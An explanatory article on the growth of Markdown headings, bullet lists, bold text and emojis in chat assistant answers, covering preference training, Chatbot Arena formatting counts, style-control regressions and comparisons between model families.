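# The growth of Markdown, bullet lists and emojis in chat assistant answers

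## How chat answers come to be formatted

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that answer questions in conversation. Their answers often contain headings, bold text, bullet points, tables and emojis, and their use of this formatting grew a great deal between 2024 and 2025. The suspected causes are the people who rate answers during training, the screens that display the answers, and the public leaderboards where developers compete.

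Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. An assistant could answer in two sentences: "Seven minutes in boiling water gives a set white and a soft yolk. For a firm yolk, leave the egg in for eleven." Or it could write this:

```
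## 🥚 How Long to Boil an Egg

- **Soft yolk:** 7 minutes
- **Firm yolk:** 11 minutes
```

Both answers contain the same two cooking times, but the second adds a heading, an emoji, two bullets and two bold labels. An app like ChatGPT turns the number signs and asterisks into a large heading and bold words, while a plain text message shows the text exactly as it appears above.

### Markdown and rendering

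The number signs and asterisks are Markdown, a plain-text notation in which such symbols mark headings, bold text and lists. The technology blogger John Gruber (2004) announced it as a tool for web writers, who would type plain text and have a program convert it into HTML, the code that browsers display. He wanted the text to be readable even unconverted, and he names plain-text email as his biggest source of inspiration on the project page, Daring Fireball's *Markdown*.

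Rendering turns the symbols into visible formatting outside the language model. The model writes two asterisks, a word and two more asterisks, and the app determines whether the reader sees a bold word. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024) recounts how dozens of programs for converting Markdown appeared in the decade after its release, while Reddit, Stack Overflow and GitHub brought the notation to millions of people. The programs differ in details, and some handle tables, which were an extension of the original notation. Because nothing in Markdown counts as a syntax error, writers often don't notice when a page renders incorrectly.

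Developers of chat models have to guess whether an answer will be displayed somewhere that renders Markdown. According to OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, quoted in a post titled *FYI* on the company's developer forum, the model leaves Markdown out of its final answers through the API by default, because the software receiving them may not render it. Emojis avoid this problem because they are ordinary characters, like letters, and nearly any modern screen can show them without Markdown support.

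### From web text to chat product

A developer builds an assistant in stages, and formatting can enter or leave at every one of them.

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (the unit of text it reads and writes, often a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a text but do little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pre-trained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and the rights of plant breeders. A model can already produce Markdown at this stage. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted 28 Markdown features in ten samples from a smaller Llama model without further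 training. A developer could strip the symbols from the training text, but that would also leave fewer examples of how to lay out code or a table.

Next the developer fine-tunes the model on example answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe. It used about 13,000 prompts, and a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers. If the examples have headings and bullets, the assistant learns to write them too. Since then, as Lambert reports, answers written by other models have largely replaced human ones at this stage, so a formatting habit can pass from one model to the next. This stage is also a good place to stop such a habit. Meta found "excessive use of emojis or exclamation points"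 in its early fine-tuning data, most of which came from models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the rules the company wrote to delete or modify those examples.

In the next stage, raters see two or more answers to one prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the labelled pairs make up the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and noted that the resulting model matched the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. Some developers have raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert this is usually reduced to a win or loss before training. The record is the same whether a rater chose an answer for its accuracy or for its tidy bullets. Lambert lists formatting habits among the known biases of preference data, though as one of the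 easier ones to detect and correct.

From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of answers A and B. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Suppose A and B have the same content, but only A has bullets, and 60 out of 100 raters choose A. The formula fits those votes if A scores 0.4 higher, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) is about 0.60, which means the bullets add 0.4 points to A's score.

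The developer now trains the assistant towards higher scores. Under PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the method Ouyang and colleagues used, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the labelled pairs. Both methods aim to maximise the score minus a penalty for straying from the model's starting behaviour. At the exact optimum, the odds of answer A over answer B are the starting odds multiplied by exp((sA − sB)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a β of 0.1 in its DPO experiments. At that value, the 0.4 points for bullets multiply the odds by exp(4), or about 55, so an assistant that initially chose the bulleted version half the time would end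 up choosing it 98% of the time. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so 98% is an upper limit for this example, but a slight preference among raters can still become a near-constant habit in the assistant. Zhang and colleagues add that format is easier to change than quality, which makes it an easier way to raise the score.

Lambert shows how two versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, answer the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The version with fine-tuning alone writes four paragraphs of prose. After DPO, the model writes two paragraphs of introduction, then five numbered points, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges, all with bold labels. The two answers contain similar information. One prompt is only an illustration, but the two versions share the same pre-trained base, so the extra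 formatting came from the preference stage, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that controls for length.

Finally, the developer of a chat product can influence formatting through the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation that users normally do not see. Lambert mentions supplying the date and patching behaviours as typical uses. The developer can also use it to ask for fewer or more lists, and can change it at any time without retraining the model.

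### What counts as format inflation

Format inflation is growth in formatting across model versions beyond what the questions call for. More bullets alone are not enough to show it.

One possible reason for the extra formatting is that answers have become longer. Lambert compares two replies to a question about sleeping better. The one from an early language model is a single sentence, and the modern one has a title, a stated goal, two labelled lists and a closing rule. But the modern reply also contains about twice as much advice, and some of its extra formatting goes with that advice. Formatting density, the number of formatting elements per 1,000 tokens, adjusts for length. If a model writes 6 bullets in 300 tokens and its successor writes 12 in 600, both have a density of 20. If the successor writes 12 bullets in 300 tokens, its density is 40.

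*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French comparison site Compar:IA, measures length and formatting separately because a longer answer may be more complete as well as more padded. A program searches each answer for emojis and for the Markdown patterns of headings, list items, bold text and code blocks. Length is measured by token count.

Some formatting also helps the reader. Numbered steps let a cook or a mechanic find their place again after looking away, a code block preserves the indentation that a program may need to run, and a table makes it easy to compare three phones on price, weight and battery life. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) treats structure as a sign of readability and clarity because headings and bullets can help comprehension. In the ChatGPT conversations it covers,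 the average answer had 2.6 headings, 6.8 bullet points, 1.9 numbered points and 10.6 pieces of bold text. That much formatting could suit a reference answer or be excessive for a simple question, so judging it requires knowing what the user asked. Comparisons over time also depend on the questions. If people ask an assistant more programming questions in 2025 than they did in 2024, its answers will contain more code blocks even if it formats each kind of answer as it did before.

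### Suspected causes

Given the training pipeline, the obvious explanation is that people and AI judges (language models that stand in for human raters) rate formatted answers more highly, and training then makes models produce more of them. The cleanest evidence would come from pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted and one plain. Zhang and colleagues built such pairs by taking answers with a given pattern, such as bold text or a list, and removing only the pattern. A rater indifferent to formatting should choose each version about half the time. In Lambert's example, formatting increases between the fine-tuned model and the preference-trained one, and finding the same increase across many prompts would also support the explanation.

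Another possible explanation is interface rendering. Once chat apps displayed Markdown properly, formatted answers became easy and pleasant to read there, and developers had less reason to limit formatting. If this drove the growth, formatting should be heavy in chat apps and light wherever the symbols would show up raw, and it should increase after an app improves its display. GPT-5's plain default in the API fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because it shows a developer adjusting a habit to suit the screen, and the habit may have come from somewhere else. Emojis also fit this explanation poorly, since they never needed Markdown rendering.

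Benchmark incentives are another possible explanation. On Chatbot Arena, a public site later called LMArena and now Arena, users choose between answers from two anonymous models, and their votes produce a ranking that developers care about. A developer who believes that voters like formatting has a motive to add more of it, regardless of what its own customers want. Evidence that a developer entered a more heavily formatted model on the leaderboard than the one it released would support this explanation. So would a drop in formatting after the site added style control, a correction for length and formatting in its regression. This explanation overlaps with rater preference, because formatting can raise a score only if voters like it or something that comes with it, but it adds that developers are aiming at the score.

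### Correlated traits

Raters can also make formatting more common without caring about it. If they reward thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be written as lists, training will produce more lists even though no rater wanted them. Lists are then a correlated trait, one that spreads because it accompanies a rewarded trait, without being rewarded itself. Similarly, a farmer who breeds chickens for heavier bodies tends to get larger eggs as well, because some of the same genes affect both.

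In nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that Zhang and colleagues tallied, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, and the winners used bold text and lists more often. These raw counts don't show whether voters were rewarding the extra words, the lists, or better content that came with both. Removing the formatting from a winning answer and holding the vote again would help to separate these explanations. If the answer still wins by the same margin, the formatting didn't affect the vote, and a developer could drop it without losing approval.

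If most winning answers contain lists, a reward model may begin to reward the list itself, not just the quality that lists correlate with. A bulleted answer then gets extra points even when it has less substance than the prose answer it beats.

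## Formatting counted in Chatbot Arena conversations, 2024 and 2025

The economist Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, counted formatting in two sets of conversations published by Chatbot Arena, one from June to August 2024 and one from April to July 2025. Together the sets hold about 242,000 comparisons, and they show how much formatting grew in about a year. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the counts are a first step toward estimating what users value in a chatbot.

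| Average per answer | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Per 1,000 tokens, 2024 | Per 1,000 tokens, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 0.72 | 3.39 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Bold passages | 6.23 | 17.95 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| Bulleted items | 5.00 | 14.50 | 8.9 | 14.6 |
| Numbered items | 3.52 | 4.62 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 | | |

The first two columns show Caoui's averages, and the last two show those averages divided by the average length. Bold passages and bullets nearly tripled, and headings increased almost fivefold. The share of answers with a table rose from 2% to 10%, and the share with an emoji rose from 2% to 15%.

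Answers varied widely around these averages. In 2025 the average number of bold passages was 18, with a standard deviation of 32. Because the count can't go below zero, a spread that wide means that many answers had few or no bold passages while some had dozens.

### Longer answers and denser formatting

Answers grew from 563 tokens in 2024 to 995 in 2025, an increase of 77%, though Caoui writes that they were twice as long. At the 2024 density, an answer of 995 tokens would have had 11 bold passages. The actual average was 18, so length accounts for about 40% of the rise in bold text. By the same calculation, it accounts for about 40% of the rise in bullets and 20% of the rise in headings. The rest of each increase came from denser formatting.

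Numbered list items became less frequent relative to answer length. At the 2024 density, the longer 2025 answers would have averaged 6.2 numbered items, but they averaged 4.6. Assistants seem to have partly switched from numbers to bullets, since numbered items fell from 41% of all list items to 24%. Bulleted and numbered items together rose from about 15 to 19 per 1,000 tokens, a much smaller percentage increase than for bullets alone. The density of bold text and headings grew more than that of list items.

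Each of these densities is one average divided by another, so long answers count for more than short ones. The density of a typical answer could be different.

For tables and emojis, Caoui reports only whether an answer had any, so their density can't be calculated. Longer answers have more chances to include one, but length explains little of the rise in emojis from 2% of answers to 15%. If every stretch of text had stayed as likely to contain an emoji as it was in 2024, a 77% increase in length would have raised the share to only about 3.5%.

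Answers grew longer outside Chatbot Arena too. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that people shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. Its ChatGPT answers average 1,230 tokens, against 348 in ShareGPT, an early collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. The comparison can't date the growth or give its exact size, because people probably share their more elaborate conversations and *SHARECHAT* pools two and a half years of them. But it suggests that developers didn't produce longer answers only for a leaderboard.

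### Changes in the models, the questions and the voters

Caoui's first period has 55 models and the second has 52. Only four of the 103 different models appear in both, so the growth comes almost entirely from new models replacing old ones. That is what format inflation means, but the number of developers also fell, from 17 to 13. If the models from the developers that left used little formatting, the average would have risen without any developer changing its style.

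The site also chooses models for each comparison at random, so a model that hardly anyone uses can count as much as a popular one. Caoui's averages therefore describe the models on the site rather than the answers most people read. The 2025 models include the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on the leaderboard but did not release.

The questions also changed. Among the English conversations, requests for practical guidance grew from 10% to 19% and requests for information from 33% to 41%, while maths fell from 11% to 4% and writing from 23% to 14%. This shift alone could have added some formatting to the answers.

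But the change in the mix of questions is too small to explain the rise. Even in the most extreme case, where every bold passage in 2024 came from answers about practical guidance, the category that grew fastest, the new mix would have raised the average only from 6.2 bold passages to 11.7, well short of 18. That case is unrealistic because each of those answers would need about 60 bold passages, so the real effect must be much smaller, unless the questions within each category also changed a lot.

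Changes in who votes are harder to check. Caoui describes the voters as researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may not resemble ordinary users. The 2025 data identify people only within a single session, so no one can tell how many 2024 voters returned. But because voters don't write the answers, a change in who votes can affect these counts only through the questions they ask, at least until developers train new models on their votes.

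The site's team published style control, which corrects the ranking for length and formatting, in late August 2024, just as the first period ended. If developers had been adding formatting mainly to climb the ranking, the correction should have discouraged it, but formatting rose steeply over the following year. This is only mild evidence against that explanation, because models take months to train and some released in 2025 may have learned from votes cast before the correction.

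### Differences between developers

To compare individual models, Caoui ran a regression that adjusts for question topic and calendar quarter and estimates how much each model differs from a reference group. That group consists of models from developers that mainly serve businesses, such as Cohere, or that don't offer their products in North America, such as Alibaba.

Table use varied widely between models. Two OpenAI models from April 2025, o3 and o4-mini, put tables in roughly 30–40% of their answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 24%, and Anthropic's Claude models rarely used tables. These percentages are approximate because the regression measures differences from the reference group. The overall figure for 2025 was only 10%, so a few models must have accounted for much of the growth in tables. Caoui found similar variation in headings and bold text. Models from xAI and Google gave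 the longest answers, followed by OpenAI's models, and Claude models gave consistently shorter ones.

Formatting differs enough between models that it can identify the developer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They replaced all the words in the answers with "xxx" and kept only the Markdown: bold, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullets and code blocks. A classifier trained on the results identified the right model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

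Many of Claude's answers had no bold text or headings, which was less common among the other four. GPT-4o tended to put a heading at the top and bold each key point in a numbered list, while Claude used plain numbers and bullets.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on four smaller open models, using a version of each trained to follow instructions and a version with only pre-training. The classifier was right 77.7% of the time with the instruction-trained versions and 38.5% with the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Models with only pre-training mostly write plain text, so the classifier has little formatting to use. Most of the difference between developers therefore comes from the later stages of training, which use example answers and preference data.

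### Newer versions compared with GPT-4o

Caoui's data end in July 2025. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), since extended to newer models, follows three product families into 2026. Every model received the same 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena's 2024 conversations, so changes in the questions did not affect the comparison.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each model's answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt and marked which had more of a given trait, such as structured formatting or bold and italic text. It could also mark both or neither as having the trait.

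The results come as a number called strength, which has two parts. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. The second part is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. Here it depends on how often the judge's pick was the newer model's answer, with chance fixed at one half:

kappa = (share of picks that went to the newer model − 0.5) / 0.5

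strength = kappa × relevance

Suppose the judge finds the newer model's answer more structured in 300 of the 500 pairs and GPT-4o's in 100, and sees no difference in the other 100. The newer model got 75% of the picks, so kappa is 0.5. The judge made a pick in 80% of pairs, so relevance is 0.8 and strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This formula simplifies to wins minus losses, divided by the number of pairs: (300 − 100)/500 = 0.4.

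Strength runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a model is level with GPT-4o. It measures how often a model uses more formatting than GPT-4o, not how much more. A model that always adds one extra bold word would score 1, the same as a model that always adds fifty. GPT-4o itself used plenty of headings and bold, so a score of 0 does not mean plain text.

| Model | Structured formatting | Bold and italics | Verbosity |
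|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.63 | −0.50 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | −0.47 | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

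Most of these values have a margin of error between 0.05 and 0.09.

Claude's formatting kept increasing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less formatting than GPT-4o, which is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found for the previous version, and Sonnet 4.5 used clearly more. Length can't explain this, because Sonnet 4.5 was about as verbose as GPT-4o. The increase from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 is less certain, because bold text barely changed, the margins of error for structured formatting overlap, and Opus is a larger model in Anthropic's range, not the next Sonnet.

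OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat, the ChatGPT version of GPT-5, used more bold or italics than GPT-4o in at least 69% of pairs. Its successor, GPT-5.1 Chat, reversed this, falling to a strength of −0.50, the largest swing for any trait in the three families. Part of the drop comes from shorter answers, since GPT-5.1 Chat was also far less verbose than GPT-4o. Strength can't separate shorter answers from sparser formatting, whereas a density could. GPT-5.3 Chat scored slightly higher on structured formatting but still well below GPT-4o.

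Answers from Google's models stayed heavily formatted throughout. The measured value for structured formatting fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but the decline may come from the judge, which is itself a Gemini model. When Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the same answers, the values were 0.68, 0.63 and 0.62. The use of bold text stayed about the same under both judges.

The choice of judge matters for the other families too. In a smaller comparison with GPT-4o mini as the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the most formatted, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 and then GPT-5.3 Chat, but the differences from GPT-4o were smaller. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 0.07 on structured formatting, too little to distinguish it from GPT-4o. The order of the three developers is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps.

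Emoji use doesn't follow the Markdown trends. All ten models scored between −0.03 and 0.08 on emoji use, so they used emojis about as often as GPT-4o did. The jump from 2% to 15% in Caoui's data probably came mostly from other models on the site. Gemini combined heavy Markdown with no extra emojis, which suggests that the two can spread separately.

OpenAI cut its formatting sharply between one version and the next, while Google kept it high and Anthropic added more. All three companies show their answers in apps that render Markdown and have models on Chatbot Arena, so it is hard to attribute the growth to a single shared pressure. Raters and leaderboards may still encourage formatting, but a developer can evidently reduce it anyway.

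### Evidence from later in 2026

The newest models in the comparison are already several versions old. Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists eight later Claude models up to October, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October too. The rise at Anthropic and the plateau at Google therefore only cover models up to spring 2026, and either could have changed since.

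One later data point for OpenAI comes from Freeburg, who had GPT-5.4 write about 10,000 words on ten topics and found no headings, bullets, bold text or numbered lists, even without an instruction to avoid them. This only weakly supports a turn towards plainer answers, because continuous prose on a set topic calls for less structure than most questions to a chatbot. The result also resembles the plain default that OpenAI set for GPT-5 in the API, so it may not show what people see in ChatGPT.

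*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 open models, one each from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), and three small commercial models from 2026. Each of the 18 models answered 279 open-ended questions at least 30 times. The researchers had removed any request for a particular format, such as "write in bullet points".

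Two answers to the same question sometimes differ in whether they use a feature at all. For headings, this happened in 8% of pairs from the same model and 40% of pairs from two different models. For lists, the figures were 7% and 16%. Whether an answer has a heading therefore depends heavily on which model wrote it, while most models use lists for the same questions.

When two answers were drawn at random from the whole collection in the same data, half the time one had a heading and the other didn't. This can only happen if close to half of all the answers have a heading. That is a large share, given that the questions included requests for jokes, poems and short emails. This figure is an average over three years of models, so it can't show whether headings were becoming more common.

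Between 2024 and 2026, the five families became more alike in their use of lists, and the difference between models fell by about 40%. Their differences in heading use showed no clear change. Qiu and colleagues also followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the stages of their training. Many of the differences in form became pronounced during fine-tuning on example answers. By the end of training, the two models differed even more in their use of headings, but less in how densely they used lists.

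The model families could have become more alike because the plainer models started using lists or because the models that used more lists cut back. Measures of disagreement can't show which happened. Repeating Caoui's counts on answers from late 2026 would, especially if the newer models answered the same questions as the old ones.

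## What Chatbot Arena voters reward

Chatbot Arena records which of two answers each user preferred, so its data can show whether people reward formatting. Formatted answers have a clear advantage in the raw votes, but most of that advantage disappears in a regression that controls for length, because heavily formatted answers tend to be long and voters prefer long answers.

### How style control works

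In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in a post titled *Does style matter?* The group wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than people expected from using them.

The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives one score to each assistant rather than to each answer. LMSYS estimates the scores with a logistic regression on a table that has one row per vote and one column per assistant. In each row, the assistant on the left of the screen gets a 1, the assistant on the right gets a −1, and every other assistant gets a 0. The outcome is 1 if the left assistant won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. The site then multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical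 Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes this rescaling as purely cosmetic.

Style control adds four columns to the table, for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold passages and list items:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g1·z1 + g2·z2 + g3·z3 + g4·z4)))

As before, sA and sB are the models' scores. Each z is the difference in one style feature, and each g is a coefficient that measures how much that difference affects the vote. The regression estimates the coefficients and the scores together.

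Suppose model A's answers are usually one unit longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of their comparisons. Without style control, those votes put A's score 0.405 above B's. LMSYS's length coefficient attributes 0.249 of that gap to the extra length. With the remaining 0.156, A would win about 54% of the time if the two models wrote equally long answers.

LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' counts by their total, (A − B)/(A + B). An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. This makes sense for length, since 20 extra tokens are barely noticeable in a long answer.

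The fraction works less well for formatting. One bullet against none gives the maximum value of 1, as does fifty against none, but thirty against twenty gives only 0.2. If every model on the site doubled its bullets, all the fractions would stay the same. Style control can therefore correct for one model formatting more than its rivals, but it can't detect an increase in formatting that affects all models equally.

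LMSYS also "normalizes" the fraction but doesn't define the term. This step most likely converts the fraction to standard deviations, so that one unit is a typical difference between two answers. If the standard deviation for length were 0.3, for example, an answer one unit longer than its rival would be almost twice as long. If the step left the fraction unchanged, one unit would be the largest possible difference, and style would have even smaller effects than the coefficients suggest.

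### The effects of length and formatting

LMSYS ran the regression with all four style features, with formatting only, and with length only. Each percentage is how often an answer would beat an otherwise equal one if it were one unit higher on that feature.

| Features in the regression | Length | List items | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 (56.2%) | 0.031 (50.8%) | 0.024 (50.6%) | 0.019 (50.5%) |
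| Formatting only | | 0.111 (52.8%) | 0.044 (51.1%) | 0.056 (51.4%) |
| Length only | 0.267 (56.6%) | | | |

Length matters far more to voters than formatting. An answer one unit higher on each of lists, headings and bold text would win 51.8% of the time, while an answer one unit higher on length alone would win more often.

Without length in the regression, the same three differences would raise the win rate to 55.3%. About two-thirds of formatting's apparent effect therefore comes from length. Little of length's apparent effect comes from formatting, since the length coefficient falls only from 0.267 to 0.249 when formatting is included.

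Even so, style control moved some models a long way in the ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models shared 6th place, and many scores were close together, so a small correction could move a model by several places. The changes were also large on prompts LMSYS classed as hard, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

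Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, even though the formatting coefficients are so small. The size of a correction also depends on how much a model's style differs from its rivals', and a model can write fairly long answers with very little Markdown. The formatting-only correction also includes part of the effect of length, which may be why Opus rose to 8th with that correction but only to 10th with both.

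Small effects on votes can become large in training. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to write either of two answers, one of which is a unit higher on all three formatting features. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier DPO example, and a reward model that had learned only the controlled effect of formatting, the assistant would write the more formatted answer 68% of the time after fully optimised training. If the reward model had learned the larger coefficients, which mix the effect of formatting with that of length, the figure would be 89%. Voters' mild taste for formatting could therefore produce some growth by itself, but growth would be much faster if the reward model also rewarded formatting as a sign of a thorough answer.

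### Emojis and enthusiasm

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, having noticed that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the assistant's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive, and instructed it to ignore whether the subject was cheerful or grim.

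| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headings | 0.0290 | |
| List items | 0.0201 | |
| Bold | 0.0135 | |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

The coefficients for length and formatting were close to those from August 2024. Emojis had almost no effect. An answer one unit higher on emojis would win 49.9% of the time, and without a margin of error, we can't tell whether the coefficient differs from zero.

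Voters rewarded enthusiasm, preferring very positive answers to neutral ones in 64% of comparisons and to negative ones in 78%. These raw win rates don't adjust for which model wrote the answer or how long it was, and the coefficients suggest a much smaller effect. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of comparisons, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests like "Roast me".

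The share of answers containing an emoji rose from 2% to 15% in a year, which is surprising if voters don't reward emojis. Voters may instead prefer cheerful answers, which tend to include emojis, so training makes both cheerfulness and emojis more common.

The regressions can't confirm this because both include tone. A useful comparison would be a regression that includes emojis but not tone. If emojis were merely correlated with tone, they would seem to be rewarded in that regression, and the effect would disappear once tone was added.

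Caoui found that the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18% between mid-2024 and mid-2025, which is too small a change to explain the rise in emojis. Even if only positive answers had emojis in 2024, and they had kept using them at the same rate, the share of answers with emojis would have risen only from 2% to 3%. So if emojis did spread with enthusiasm, models must also have started using them much more often in enthusiastic answers. That could happen if developers trained new models on the output of a few emoji-heavy ones, but it's impossible to tell from the votes whether they did.

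Caoui's own estimate for emojis is positive, even after controlling for tone. With a user of average tastes, an answer with an emoji would beat an otherwise equal answer without one about 52% of the time. The average effect is small in both analyses, although they measure emojis differently. Caoui records only whether an answer has any, while Chen and colleagues compare the number in each answer. Caoui also uses only English conversations and includes votes from after April 2025.

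### Formatting in the raw votes

Findeis and colleagues seem to contradict LMSYS. They analysed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena and found that voters favoured structured formatting most, ahead of factual correctness.

| Trait the answer has more of | Strength |
|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 |
| Verbosity | 0.16 |
| Factual correctness | 0.11 |
| Examples | 0.10 |
| Confident statements | 0.10 |
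| Conciseness | −0.09 |

Strength is calculated as in the comparison with GPT-4o, but here an AI judge's picks are compared with the users' votes. A strength of 0.17 could mean that out of 100 pairs, users voted for the more structured answer in 40 and the less structured one in 23, with no clear choice or no difference in the other 37.

The conversations come from June to August 2024, just before LMSYS published its coefficients, so a change in voters' tastes is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The results differ mainly because Findeis and colleagues measure each trait without holding the others constant. They note that their results are correlations and that a trait's high value can come from a related trait.

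Suppose, for example, that voters care only about length and choose the longer answer in 60 out of 100 pairs. The longer answer is more structured in 80 of the 100 pairs and less structured in the other 20. If voters choose the longer answer at the same rate in both groups, the more structured answer wins 48 of the 80 pairs and 8 of the 20, or 56 in total. Structure then has a strength of (56 − 44)/100 = 0.12, even though no voter considered it.

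The two analyses also define formatting differently. LMSYS counts symbols, while an AI judge's answer about structured formatting may also depend on how well the content is organised. Some of the 0.17 could therefore reflect a preference for clear explanations, which counting symbols would not measure.

LMSYS's regression is better evidence than the raw correlation of whether voters like formatting itself. The raw correlation still matters because a reward model trained on these votes may learn to reward the formatting itself.

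Findeis and colleagues also compared different kinds of raters using *MultiPref*, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| Bold and italics | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.21 |
| Verbosity | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

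All three groups favoured structured and verbose answers, the experts somewhat less than the others. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules. That would fit the idea that people use formatting as a sign of quality when the content is hard to assess. But the experts' preference was only slightly weaker, so a lack of expertise can explain only a small part of the preference for these answers. GPT-4 Turbo's stronger preference is only a correlation. Pairs of answers with controlled formatting are a better test of bias in AI judges.

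### Questions and users that favour formatting

If formatting helps readers, voters should prefer it more for some questions than for others. Caoui tested this with a model of users' tastes that includes length, formatting, tone and reading difficulty. It also adjusts for which chatbot wrote the answer and lets each taste vary with the question and the user.

Tables had the largest effect of any formatting feature, but the effect varied greatly by task. For a user with average tastes, an answer with a table would beat an otherwise equal one about 60% of the time for information requests, 58% for practical guidance and 47% for writing tasks. Bold text helped most with information and maths, and had no effect on writing.

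Voters reward formatting in other tasks but not in writing tasks, which is the best evidence in the votes that formatting serves readers. A table can help someone choose a phone, but it's no use in a cover letter. If voters were simply impressed by formatting, they would probably reward it in both.

Style control in the overall ranking uses one coefficient per feature for all questions, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version has a term for tables. A developer could still gain votes by adding tables to answers about facts and products. Table use rose over the year, which is consistent with developers seeking votes but also with tables being useful to readers.

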